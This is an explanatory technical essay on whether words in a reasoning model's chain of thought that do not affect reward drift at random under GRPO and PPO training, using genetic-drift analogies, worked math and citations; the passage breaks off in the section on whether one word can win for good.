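# Neutral drift of reasoning tokens that do not affect reward, under sequence-level credit assignment

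## How one score comes to train every word of the reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, usually called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the final answers, and an update makes the better-marked attempts more likely. In outcome-based training, the working itself is not marked, and after enough training it can turn strange. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists poor readability and mixed languages among the faults of R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

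*Neutral drift* is one proposed explanation. Much of the wording in a chain of thought doesn't affect the answer, yet each update still shifts the probability of that wording. On this view, the wording could drift at random, as genes with no effect on survival do in a finite population.

### The update

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling program draws one. The model, viewed as a distribution over next tokens, is called a *policy*. A complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a *rollout*.

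A verifier then scores the rollout. The simplest kind, described in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), gives 1 if a rule-based check accepts the output and 0 otherwise. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's verifier matched the answer or executed the code, and also checked that the reasoning was between the right tags, regardless of its content.

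So the training program has one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. The policy-gradient update applies that number to all of them:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q$ for the prompt, $o_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $o_{<t}$ for everything before it. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the token the model wrote. $A$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. Training makes the rollout's tokens more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. $A$ has no index $t$ because, under *sequence-level credit assignment*, every token gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed.

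The most common baseline today comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the program samples a group of $G$ rollouts (64 in that paper), and rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts answer a question correctly, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. In a correct rollout, tokens in the decisive line of algebra, tokens in an earlier false start and every comma all get the same advantage. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to this sum. The full objective also includes *clipping*, which stops an update once a token's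 probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and a *KL penalty*, which discourages divergence from a fixed reference model.

Using one score to train every word works because helpful steps appear more often in rollouts that end well. Over many rollouts, these steps receive more positive advantage than negative, although each single update is noisy.

Some methods assign credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tries process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, usually estimates advantages with a learned value function, which predicts the reward from the text so far. At some settings, an accurate value function would give a useless token an advantage near zero. But as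 *DeepSeekMath* points out, it is hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the last one, as it normally does. Sharing one advantage across all tokens is still current practice. For example, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and also sets the KL penalty to zero.

Suppose a model has to count the pens in three boxes. It has written "Each box holds 12 pens," and the next word will be "so" or "thus", each with probability one half. Whichever it writes, it goes on to answer 36. If the rollout has a positive advantage, the update makes the word it wrote a little more likely at this point, and the other word less likely.

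### Genetic drift

Biologists have a developed theory of this sort of change. Many genes exist in several variants, or alleles, and the differences between some of them don't affect survival or reproduction. If a population has ten copies of allele A and ten of allele B, and each of the 20 copies in the next generation descends from a randomly chosen copy in this one, the chance of another ten-ten split is only about 18%. If the split is instead twelve to eight, the following generation is drawn from a 60:40 mix, and nothing pulls the frequencies back towards even. They keep changing at random until all 20 copies are the same allele. This is called *fixation*, and without mutation or migration it is permanent. The probability that a neutral allele becomes fixed equals its present frequency.

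Drift is slower in larger populations because random sampling effects cancel out more fully. If an allele has frequency $p$ among $N$ copies, the variance of its change in one generation is $p(1-p)/N$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the typical change in one generation is 11 percentage points with 20 copies and about 1 point with 2,000. The expected time to fixation from the same start is about $1.4N$ generations, or 28 in the small population and 2,800 in the large one. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most of the genetic changes that spread through a population do so by drift, while the prevailing view attributed nearly all of them to natural selection.

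In language model training, "so" and "thus" correspond to the alleles, their probabilities to the allele frequencies, and the random sampling of rollouts to random reproduction. The analogy is weakest for population size. A new generation completely replaces the old one, but an update moves the policy only slightly towards or away from the sampled rollouts, so the number of rollouts alone cannot determine how fast the probabilities drift.

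### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no standard statement. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 October 2025 by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, lists six possible causes of odd reasoning text. The fifth is "natural drift", the hypothesis that human language is not a stable equilibrium under reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, so the wording drifts away from it in what amounts to a random walk. 1a3orn compares this to people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would change without necessarily suiting the island any better. In the first hypothesis on the list, by contrast, a new language emerges because it helps the model solve problems.

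1a3orn also predicted that, if the wording is arbitrary, penalizing non-human language should not reduce performance. 1a3orn believed that it does reduce performance somewhat, and concluded that drift probably isn't the complete explanation. A commenter, emanuelr, objected that PPO and GRPO both discourage large departures from the starting model.

The passage on natural drift doesn't give a mechanism. 1a3orn comes closest to one elsewhere in the same post, observing that a successful rollout makes every action in it slightly more likely, but uses this to support a different hypothesis. Later that month, another LessWrong user, jr (2025), focused on the mechanism in *jr's Shortform*. The reward depends only on the output, jr wrote, but PPO rewards or penalises the entire sequence, including the chain of thought, and this could allow a "semantic drift" confined to the chain of thought.

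jr went on to explain why strange words become more common as training proceeds: average reward rises, so these words receive ever stronger reward. This step fails, because the update multiplies by advantage and not by raw reward. When seven of eight rollouts succeed, the GRPO advantage of a correct one is 0.38, against 1.73 when only two did. A good value function in PPO would likewise raise its baseline as the model improved. jr had little confidence in the idea anyway. A longer draft, *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, has jr finding it "extremely hard to believe" and asking readers for critical flaws.

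Neutral drift combines 1a3orn's random walk with jr's point about the whole sequence. The idea came up again in the 2026 discussion under *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a LessWrong post arguing that odd-looking reasoning mostly imitates human shorthand. One commenter attributed the peculiar style of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to language drift, since nothing in training pushed it to keep writing like a human. The post's author replied that drift towards wording "neither more nor less expressive" is a distinct threat model that the post had not argued against. But the author thought it unlikely, given how developers pretrain and midtrain models and what is known about the plasticity of neural networks.

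### What counts as a neutral choice

For any of this to be testable, "makes no difference" needs a definition. Given a prompt $q$ and the text so far $o_{<t}$, the choice between tokens $a$ and $b$ is *neutral* if

$$P(r = 1 \mid q, o_{<t}, a) \;=\; P(r = 1 \mid q, o_{<t}, b)$$

where the probability covers everything the current model might go on to write. (For graded rewards, put expected reward in place of the probability.)

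Under this definition, neutrality is a property of the choice between tokens, not of any one token. A model might reason worse without any connective, even though "so" and "thus" serve it equally well. Neutrality also depends on the model and the reward. If a model has picked up the habit of writing "thus" before its final conclusion and "so" before one more step, an early "thus" could cut the reasoning short, and the choice would no longer be neutral. Under a language-consistency term like the one DeepSeek added when it trained the full R1, the choice between an English word and its Chinese equivalent affects reward even where it has no effect on the answer.

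Two alternative tokens must rarely lead to exactly the same success rate. Alleles are rarely exactly neutral either, and biologists' rule of thumb is that drift overwhelms selection when an allele's advantage is smaller than one divided by the effective population size. Similarly, a difference in success rate between tokens ought to have little effect on the updates if it is much smaller than the noise in those updates.

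Two other kinds of text look much like neutral wording. One is useless text that correlates with success. A model might tend to repeat a word after good reasoning, so that the repetition appears more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones without having helped any of them. The word then looks valuable when counted across whole rollouts, even though swapping it while holding the preceding text fixed changes nothing. 1a3orn's "spandrels", a name borrowed from evolutionary biology, are of this kind. The claim that training reinforces them is about selection, in which a token becomes more or less likely because of the average advantage that accompanies it, rather than about a random walk.

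The other kind looks meaningless but helps. 1a3orn suggests that a long run of filler might push a stale line of reasoning out of the immediate context and make room for a new one. If so, removing the filler should lower the success rate, so the choice to write it was not neutral.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* divides the possibilities in a similar way, into meaningless artifacts of training, vestigial text left behind by credit assignment, and compressed or alien reasoning that helps the model reach its answer. Neutral drift is most like the first. But the post attributes those artifacts to unstable training, whereas drift can happen in stable training too, because an update that works as designed would still change the probabilities of "so" and "thus".

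### Language drift before reasoning models

Well before reasoning models existed, Lewis and colleagues (2017) reported that reinforcement learning could pull agents that negotiated with each other away from human language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, then measured this drift in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the first agent's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The update was the usual one, multiplying the log-probability of each English token by a single end-of-sequence reward minus a baseline.

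The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of this drift from English seems not to have helped the German. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English could not change, the German still reached 22.37. When they also rewarded the first agent for plausible English, the German scored 26.88 or above, higher than in the unconstrained run.

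That is consistent with neutral drift but doesn't establish it. The second agent saw only the English sentence, so few of its word choices can have been neutral, and the two agents were adapting to each other throughout. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes the worst drift among its speakers and listeners to this mutual adaptation. "Language drift" was an established term by then. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, use it for the way dialogue agents slowly lose the syntax and meaning of language once developers fine-tune them only to complete a task.

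*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) reduces the problem to a game small enough to solve on paper. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message, so the ordinary English code and its exact reverse are equally good. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English message for the shape, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor presses the button that the message names. Under gradient ascent, $\theta_I$ changes at the rate $\theta_E - \tfrac12$ and $\theta_E$ at the rate $\theta_I - \tfrac12$, so the pair ends up with the reversed code whenever the two probabilities initially sum to less than 1. For example, if $\theta_E$ starts at 60% and $\theta_I$ at 30%, the executor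 ends up pressing blue every time it receives "push red".

This result involves no randomness, since the starting point fully determines the outcome. The individual messages also aren't equally good. With the executor at 60%, "push red" is the better message to send on seeing a triangle, and "push blue" wins only 40% of the time. The two complete codes earn the same reward, but at almost every point during training the gradient favours one message over the other. Equal reward for two codes therefore doesn't by itself imply a random walk between them.

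The closest thing to a formal treatment for reasoning models is *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), which defines language drift as the expected KL divergence of the model from a fixed distribution of human language. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-only reinforcement learning puts no upper bound on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example reasoning, does. They credit Korbak and colleagues (2025) with the informal version, that outcome-only reinforcement learning may no longer give a model any incentive to stay legible. They also note that this training permits drift but does not in itself cause it. Their proof treats a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. Because the proof specifies no update rule, the theorem cannot give the speed or likelihood of drift.

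## What a single update does to a token that does not matter

What happens to "so" and "thus" depends on the update rule, so it can't be derived from Sullivan and Koller's theorem, which covers any training run in which expected reward never falls.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO's advantage is the same at every position in a rollout if the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted. This is because the reward still to come is the same at every position, and the whole group shares one baseline. They add that when one correct step in the middle makes a rollout succeed, the update reinforces all of its tokens equally, including "irrelevant preamble and filler".

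The theorem describes the advantage within one rollout, but the change in a word's probability depends on all the rollouts, including successful ones with a different word in the same place. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training makes filler more common.

### Why the average push is zero

Suppose all $G$ rollouts for the pen problem begin with "Each box holds 12 pens," and then continue with either "so" or "thus". Let $p$ be the probability of "thus" and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its *log-odds*, which are 0 when $p$ is one half and about 2.2 when $p$ is 90%. For simplicity, we treat $z$ as a parameter that affects only this choice.

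Let $x_g$ be 1 if rollout $g$ contains "thus" at this point and 0 if it contains "so". The log-probability of the word that the model wrote has slope $1-p$ in $z$ if the word was "thus" and $-p$ if it was "so". Both cases are $x_g - p$, so the update is

$$\Delta z = \frac{s}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g\,(x_g - p)$$

where $s$ is the step size.

If the choice is neutral, the word in a rollout carries no information about the reward. It therefore carries none about the advantages either, because the program computes them from the rewards alone. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the average of $x_g - p$ is

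$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0$$

So the expected change in the log-odds is zero, whatever the advantages are.

The updates to a token that doesn't affect reward cancel on average even among successful rollouts. Suppose the model writes "thus" with probability $p = 0.9$ and "so" otherwise. Nine in ten successful rollouts then contain "thus", and each pushes its log-odds up in proportion to $1 - p = 0.1$. The other one in ten contains "so" and pushes them down in proportion to $p = 0.9$, which exactly cancels the increase. An update on one successful rollout therefore reinforces every token in it, but averaged over successful rollouts, a token that doesn't affect reward gets no net reinforcement.

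*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for a full vocabulary. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. The update changes the logit of the token that the model wrote in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $p$ is that token's probability. It changes the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $-A\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of $v$. If the advantage doesn't depend on the token, the changes to each logit again average to zero over the tokens that the model might have written.

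Filler gets the same advantage as every other token, but by the formula above, the push it receives also depends on how likely the model was to write it. A token with a 99% probability gets only a fiftieth of the push it would get at 50%. The update therefore affects filler most where the model has a real choice of wording.

A neutral word would gain nothing on average even if the update multiplied by raw reward, so that nothing ever got a negative advantage, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and reinforcing "so" takes probability from "thus". This is a stronger reply to jr's argument that strange words receive ever more reward as the average reward rises.

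This result assumes that each choice has its own parameter. In a real network, choices share parameters, so an update that favours "thus" in a context where it helps could also make it more likely in the pen problem. The zero covers only the effect of the neutral choice itself.

### Eight rollouts

Suppose $G = 8$, $p = \tfrac12$, and three of the eight rollouts are correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO advantages depend only on the number of correct rollouts $n^+$ and wrong rollouts $n^-$. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives them as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$ for a wrong one. In this example, they are +1.29 and −0.77.

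A correct rollout with "thus" raises the log-odds of "thus" over "so" by $1.29 \times 0.5s / 8$, or about $0.08s$, and a correct one with "so" lowers them by the same amount. A wrong rollout with "thus" lowers them by about $0.05s$, and a wrong one with "so" raises them by about $0.05s$, because making "so" less likely makes "thus" more likely.

Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the $p$ in the formula drops out, and the update is $s/8$ times the summed advantages of the rollouts that contain "thus". Suppose four rollouts contain it. If two of them are correct, the sum is $2(1.29) - 2(0.77) = 1.03$ and the log-odds rise by $0.13s$. If only one is correct, the sum is −1.03 and the log-odds fall by $0.13s$.

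Since the word has no effect on the outcome, the three successes are equally likely to fall on any three of the eight rollouts. That makes 56 arrangements, with these results:

| Correct rollouts among the four with "thus" | Chance | Change in the log-odds of "thus" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | −0.39*s* |
| 1 | 43% | −0.13*s* |
| 2 | 43% | +0.13*s* |
| 3 | 7% | +0.39*s* |

The four outcomes average to zero, but none of them is zero, so with three successes and an even split of the words, the probability of "thus" must change. If $s$ were 1, the most common upward change would raise it from 50% to about 53%, and the next batch of rollouts would start from the new probability.

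### How large the noise is

For given advantages, the terms of the sum are independent, and each $x_g$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages average exactly 1 in any group with both successes and failures. So for such a group

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z) = \frac{s^2\,p(1-p)}{G}$$

When $p$ is one half, the typical change is $0.18s$ with 8 rollouts and $0.06s$ with 64. When $p$ is 99%, it is $0.035s$ with 8 rollouts. The formula resembles the one for genetic drift, with $G$ in place of the population size, but it includes the step size and describes log-odds rather than frequencies.

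The average is still zero if only some of the rollouts reach the choice, as normally happens further into a response. For example, if only one of the eight rollouts reaches the choice and that rollout is correct, the word it contains gains $0.08s$ over the other.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for random-reward training, in which a coin toss replaces the check of the answer, so every token choice is neutral. Swapping all the zeros and ones in a group of coin-toss rewards gives an equally likely group with every advantage reversed, so the gradient averages to zero, but its covariance does not. The result applies to all the model's parameters at once, so it doesn't need the simplifying assumption that each token choice has its own parameters. It does require the rewards to be independent of the whole response, which they aren't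 in ordinary training.

Other work on credit assignment describes this effect as noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) models the advantage of a rollout as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The update to one token then has a part due to its own contribution and a part due to the other tokens' contributions, which the paper calls "aliased credit". For a neutral token the first part is zero, so the whole update is aliased credit. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise treats full-size updates to tokens that have little to do with the image as gradient noise. Both papers treat the noise as an inefficiency to remove, while the drift argument concerns how it affects the wording if it is not removed.

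### What the baseline changes

The average update is zero with or without a baseline, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token. Mishra and colleagues give the standard proof. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward changes the expected update at a position by $b$ times the sum of the gradients of all the token probabilities there. Those probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero.

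The baseline does change the variance. If the model solves the problem with probability $q$ and the program subtracts a fixed $b$ without any further scaling, the variance for a neutral choice is

$$\frac{s^2\,p(1-p)}{G}\,\bigl[\,q(1-q) + (q-b)^2\,\bigr]$$

At a success rate of 90%, the bracketed term is 0.9 with no baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9, so subtracting the average reward removes nine tenths of the variance.

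*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of the response. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation estimates this covariance from the sample of $G$ rollouts. For a neutral choice the true covariance is zero, but a sample of eight rollouts will usually show some correlation between word and outcome by chance, and the update changes the word's probability accordingly.

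The usual proof requires a baseline that is independent of the rollout, but the group mean includes the rollout's own reward. Han and Hu show that using the group mean instead of the average of the other rollouts only multiplies the update by $(G-1)/G$. The expected push on a neutral choice is therefore still zero, and with eight rollouts the step is an eighth smaller.

For a single neutral choice, the squared score $(x_g-p)^2$ is unrelated to the reward, so the formula above is smallest at $b = q$. The average reward isn't generally the baseline that minimizes the variance of the whole gradient, though. Han and Hu expect that baseline to be higher, because longer responses have larger scores and tend to earn more reward.

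Dividing by the standard deviation undoes much of the reduction. In a group with seven successes out of eight, the squared advantages average 0.11 before the division and 1 after it, so the division makes the noise three times as large. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing, avoids this.

If rewards are graded, the division can also make updates favor one of two words with the same average reward. Suppose "thus" always leads to a reward of 0, while "so" leads to 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Both average 0. But in a group of two with one of each, "thus" gets the higher reward nine times in ten, and the division gives the word with the higher reward an advantage of exactly 1, whatever the size of the gap. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because two words with the same success rate have the same distribution of rewards.

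*Score centering*, the other subject of Han and Hu's paper, subtracts the score's average instead of the reward's. In the simple case above, that average is already zero. It may not be zero when one program samples the rollouts and another trains on them, since the two compute slightly different probabilities. Training programs correct for this with a ratio of probabilities, which they often clip or truncate. Han and Hu show that when a program clips or truncates this ratio token by token, subtracting the group mean no longer removes the resulting bias. Updates could then push a neutral choice in one direction if good rollouts reach it more often than bad ones. Clipping inside the GRPO objective has a related effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that under coin-flip noise in the rewards, the expected gradient is zero inside the clipping interval but can be non-zero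 outside it.

### Groups with only one outcome

If the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail, their advantages are all zero, and the group's rewards do not change the probability of "so" or "thus". *PowerAtlas* (2026), a paper on scheduling electricity and computing, proves this and notes that a KL penalty may still contribute a gradient for such a group.

How often all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail depends on the success rate. With eight rollouts, this happens in only one group in 128 at a success rate of 50%. It happens in 43% of groups at 90%, and in 92% at 99%. For a neutral choice under GRPO, the average variance is the earlier formula multiplied by the share of mixed groups. As a model masters a problem, its neutral wording therefore gets fewer random pushes, but the remaining ones are on average as strong as before, even when only one of the eight rollouts fails.

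### PPO and the value function

PPO can treat a neutral token quite differently, because its baseline, the value function, may change from one position to the next. With right-or-wrong rewards, $V(s_t)$ is the estimated probability of success from the state $s_t$, meaning the prompt and the text so far. The usual recipe for turning these estimates into advantages is generalized advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Without discounting, it is

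$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\delta_t$ is the amount by which the token at position $t$ changes the estimate. For the last token, the actual reward $R$ takes the place of a new estimate. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the estimate looks.

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, so the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value of the text so far. The update to a neutral word is still noisy, but if the value function is accurate, the variance of that noise is proportional to $V(1-V)$. This product is 0.25 when success is 50% likely, 0.09 when it is 90% likely and about 0.01 when it is 99% likely.

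Suppose three of the eight rollouts for a problem succeed. One of these three has worked out the number of pens and only has to restate it, so it is 99% likely to succeed. GRPO gives the closing words an advantage of 1.29, the same as the step that solved the problem, while PPO gives them about 0.01. This is because GRPO compares the outcome with the success rate expected at the start of the response, while PPO compares it with the probability of success just before the closing words.

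At $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate value function adds variance to the updates on neutral words but does not systematically favour one word over another, because its estimate depends only on the text before the word.

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of any token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in estimated success from adding that token. If "so" and "thus" lead to the same success rate and the value function reflects this, the change is zero for both. The choice between them then contributes nothing to the update, whereas at $\lambda = 1$ it contributes a random term that averages zero.

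But at $\lambda = 0$ the value function's errors determine the update for a token that doesn't affect the reward. If the value function rates the text at 0.52 after "thus" and 0.50 after "so", the update favours "thus" every time, even though the reward is the same for both, until further training of the value function corrects the error.

Language-model training typically uses values closer to $\lambda = 1$. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), developers commonly switch off discounting to avoid penalising long responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for fine-tuning. For long chains of thought, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) suggests 0.95 for the policy's advantages and 1 for training the value function. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026)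 use 1 for both in the main experiments of *TPPO*. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO was stable below 1 and unstable at 1, but each run used only four to eight problems, and the problems differed between runs.

At 0.95 rather than 1, the final reward reaches a token 100 places before the end with a weight of only 0.6%, so most of the token's advantage comes from changes in estimated success over the next few dozen tokens. A neutral word just before a decisive step still gets credit or blame for how that step happens to turn out, while one in a long stretch of routine working gets very little, provided the value function is accurate.

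Wang and colleagues tested that proviso for standard PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They took responses to 64 training problems, stopped each response at nine points and sampled 128 continuations from every point to estimate the true chance of success. They then checked how often the value function got the direction of change between neighbouring points right. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where guessing would give about 50%. In one response, a false claim cut the chance of success estimated from the continuations by 99 percentage points, while the value function's estimate rose by 4.

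Their own method, which builds each value from a running sum of contributions, did slightly better. When they trained both kinds of value function on the same fixed policy, theirs was right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard one trained with the same loss.

These tests compared points about a tenth of a response apart. Such value functions are unlikely to detect that a single "thus" made no difference. So PPO's protection of neutral words at low $\lambda$ is mostly theoretical at present, and using a low $\lambda$ with a poor value function could replace random pushes with consistent ones. At $\lambda = 1$ the average push stays at zero, but a poor value function reduces noise much less than an accurate one would.

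## How fast the noise adds up

Each update shifts the log-odds of "thus" over "so" by a small random amount that averages zero. These shifts accumulate over many updates because nothing in the reward pulls the log-odds back. Except where a paper is named, the estimates below are original and derived from the variance of a single update.

### A random walk in log-odds

The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After $T$ updates, as long as $p$ has not moved far from its starting value, the typical displacement of the log-odds is

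$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{T\,p(1-p)}{G}}$$

With a step size of $s = 0.1$, groups of 16 rollouts and an even choice, a typical step is 0.0125, which moves the probability of "thus" by about 0.3 percentage points. After about 6,400 updates, the typical displacement is 1, which takes the probability from 50% to either 73% or 27%. Steps of the same size that all went in one direction would cover that distance in 80 updates.

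The number of updates is inversely proportional to the square of the step size, so for groups of 16 it rises from 6,400 at $s = 0.1$ to about 640,000 at $s = 0.01$. It is also proportional to the group size, so at $s = 0.1$ it is 3,200 for groups of 8 and 25,600 for groups of 64. These figures count only groups that contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 90%, nearly a fifth of groups of 16 are all correct, so 6,400 updates would require about 7,900 groups.

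These are typical values for one choice. A model has a great many such choices, and when the typical displacement reaches 1, roughly a third of them will have moved further than that. A reader who notices only the strangest wording in a chain of thought is seeing the choices that moved furthest.

In this literature, *drift* can mean random change, as in genetics, or average change, as in probability theory. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the second meaning when it splits a GRPO update into a "population drift" and two noise terms, one from sampling the rollouts and one from estimating advantages in a finite group. For a neutral choice the population drift is zero, so the two noise terms produce all the movement.

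### The comparison with genetics

The model of genetic drift used so far, with its variance of $p(1-p)/N$ per generation, is called the Wright–Fisher model. To compare it with training, we need the variance of the probability $p$ instead of the log-odds. A small change $\Delta z$ in the log-odds changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta z$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p) \approx \frac{s^2\,p^3(1-p)^3}{G}$$

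This doesn't match the genetic formula for any fixed $N$. With $s = 0.1$ and $G = 16$, a choice at 50% drifts like an allele in a population of 25,600 copies. At 99%, the equivalent population is about 16 million. Drift under ordinary gradient updates therefore slows down near 0 and 1 far more than genetic drift does.

The match is exact for a different update, the *natural gradient*, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the model's output distribution. For a choice between two words, this means dividing the step in log-odds by $p(1-p)$. If the update then acts on the probability directly, its variance is

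$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p) = \frac{s^2\,p(1-p)}{G}$$

which is the Wright–Fisher form with an effective population of $G/s^2$. With the same settings that is 1,600, and the mean time to fixation from an even start is about 2,200 updates. This resolves the problem with the analogy that came up earlier, that the number of rollouts alone can't set the speed. Because an update replaces only a small part of the old policy, a group of 16 rollouts acts like a much larger population, and cutting the step size by ten makes it act like one a hundred times larger still.

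The 2,200 isn't directly comparable with the 6,400 above, because dividing by $p(1-p)$ makes the first step from an even choice four times as large. With $s$ cut to a quarter under the natural gradient, both kinds of update start with steps of 0.0125. The mean number of updates until either word reaches a given probability is then:

| Probability reached | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
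| 90% | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| 99% | 380,000 | 33,000 |
| 99.9% | 3.3 million | 35,000 |
| 100% | never | 35,500 |

The last figure assumes that the update acts on the probability. If it acts on the log-odds, as it would in a language model, the curved relation between the two also pulls the probability towards 1/2 by an average of $(1-2p)s^2/2G$ per update, which is just enough to prevent permanent fixation.

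The plain gradient also gives a rare word a better chance of taking over than the natural gradient does. Under the plain gradient, the log-odds are equally likely to go up or down, and a word that starts at a probability of 10% reaches 99% before it falls to 1% about 26% of the time. Under the natural gradient acting on the probability, the figure is 9%, close to the 10% chance that a neutral allele with a frequency of 10% has of taking over in genetics. So random plain-gradient updates replace common wording with rare wording more often than the genetic analogy suggests, although they take longer to do it.

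Two recent papers apply the Wright–Fisher model to language-model training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat a model's possible solutions to a problem as a handful of competing types. In their equation, an average push and random noise together change the list of probabilities $p$, and the covariance of the noise per unit of time is

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\nu}{G}\,\Sigma(p)$$

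Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nu$ is a constant for the speed of diffusion. $\Sigma(p)$ is the Wright–Fisher covariance, which for two types reduces to $p(1-p)$. Rad and colleagues describe the noise term as equivalent to genetic drift. That equivalence would make the effective population $G/(\eta^2\nu)$, in line with the $G/s^2$ above, but the equation doesn't give a time to fixation without a value for $\nu$.

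This noise term fits the natural gradient, not plain GRPO. Rad and colleagues take $\Sigma(p)/G$ from the variance of the score, which describes noise in the logits. Converting this to noise in the probabilities requires multiplying each change in the logits by $p(1-p)$, as they do when deriving the average push of plain GRPO. For two types, the variance is then again proportional to $p^3(1-p)^3$. The difference is small near 50% but large near 0% and 100%. If the two versions agree at 50%, the published equation has about 640 times too much variance at 99%. It therefore makes fixation look much easier than it is under the update that the paper otherwise analyses.

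Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, attribute GRPO's loss of diversity to drift. In their model, GRPO gives all correct chains of thought the same score, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them stays constant on average. Sampling noise then moves the policy among the correct solutions until it "fixates on a corner or a small subset". Their noise term also has the Wright–Fisher form, with the batch size $B$ as the population. The term contains no step size, so a unit of time in the equation is one update only if $s$ is 1. In that case, a batch of 16 would reach fixation in about 22 updates. If the noise has this form, the equation supports a claim about where the process ends, but not about whether a real run is long enough to get there.

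The papers also disagree about the average effect of the updates. Rad and colleagues find that plain GRPO systematically favours whichever correct solution is already most common, which would mean that its loss of diversity is not neutral drift.

### Whether one word can win for good

It isn't obvious that a neutral choice between tokens must end with only one of them in use, because a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. This differs from genetics, where an allele can't reproduce once it has no copies left.

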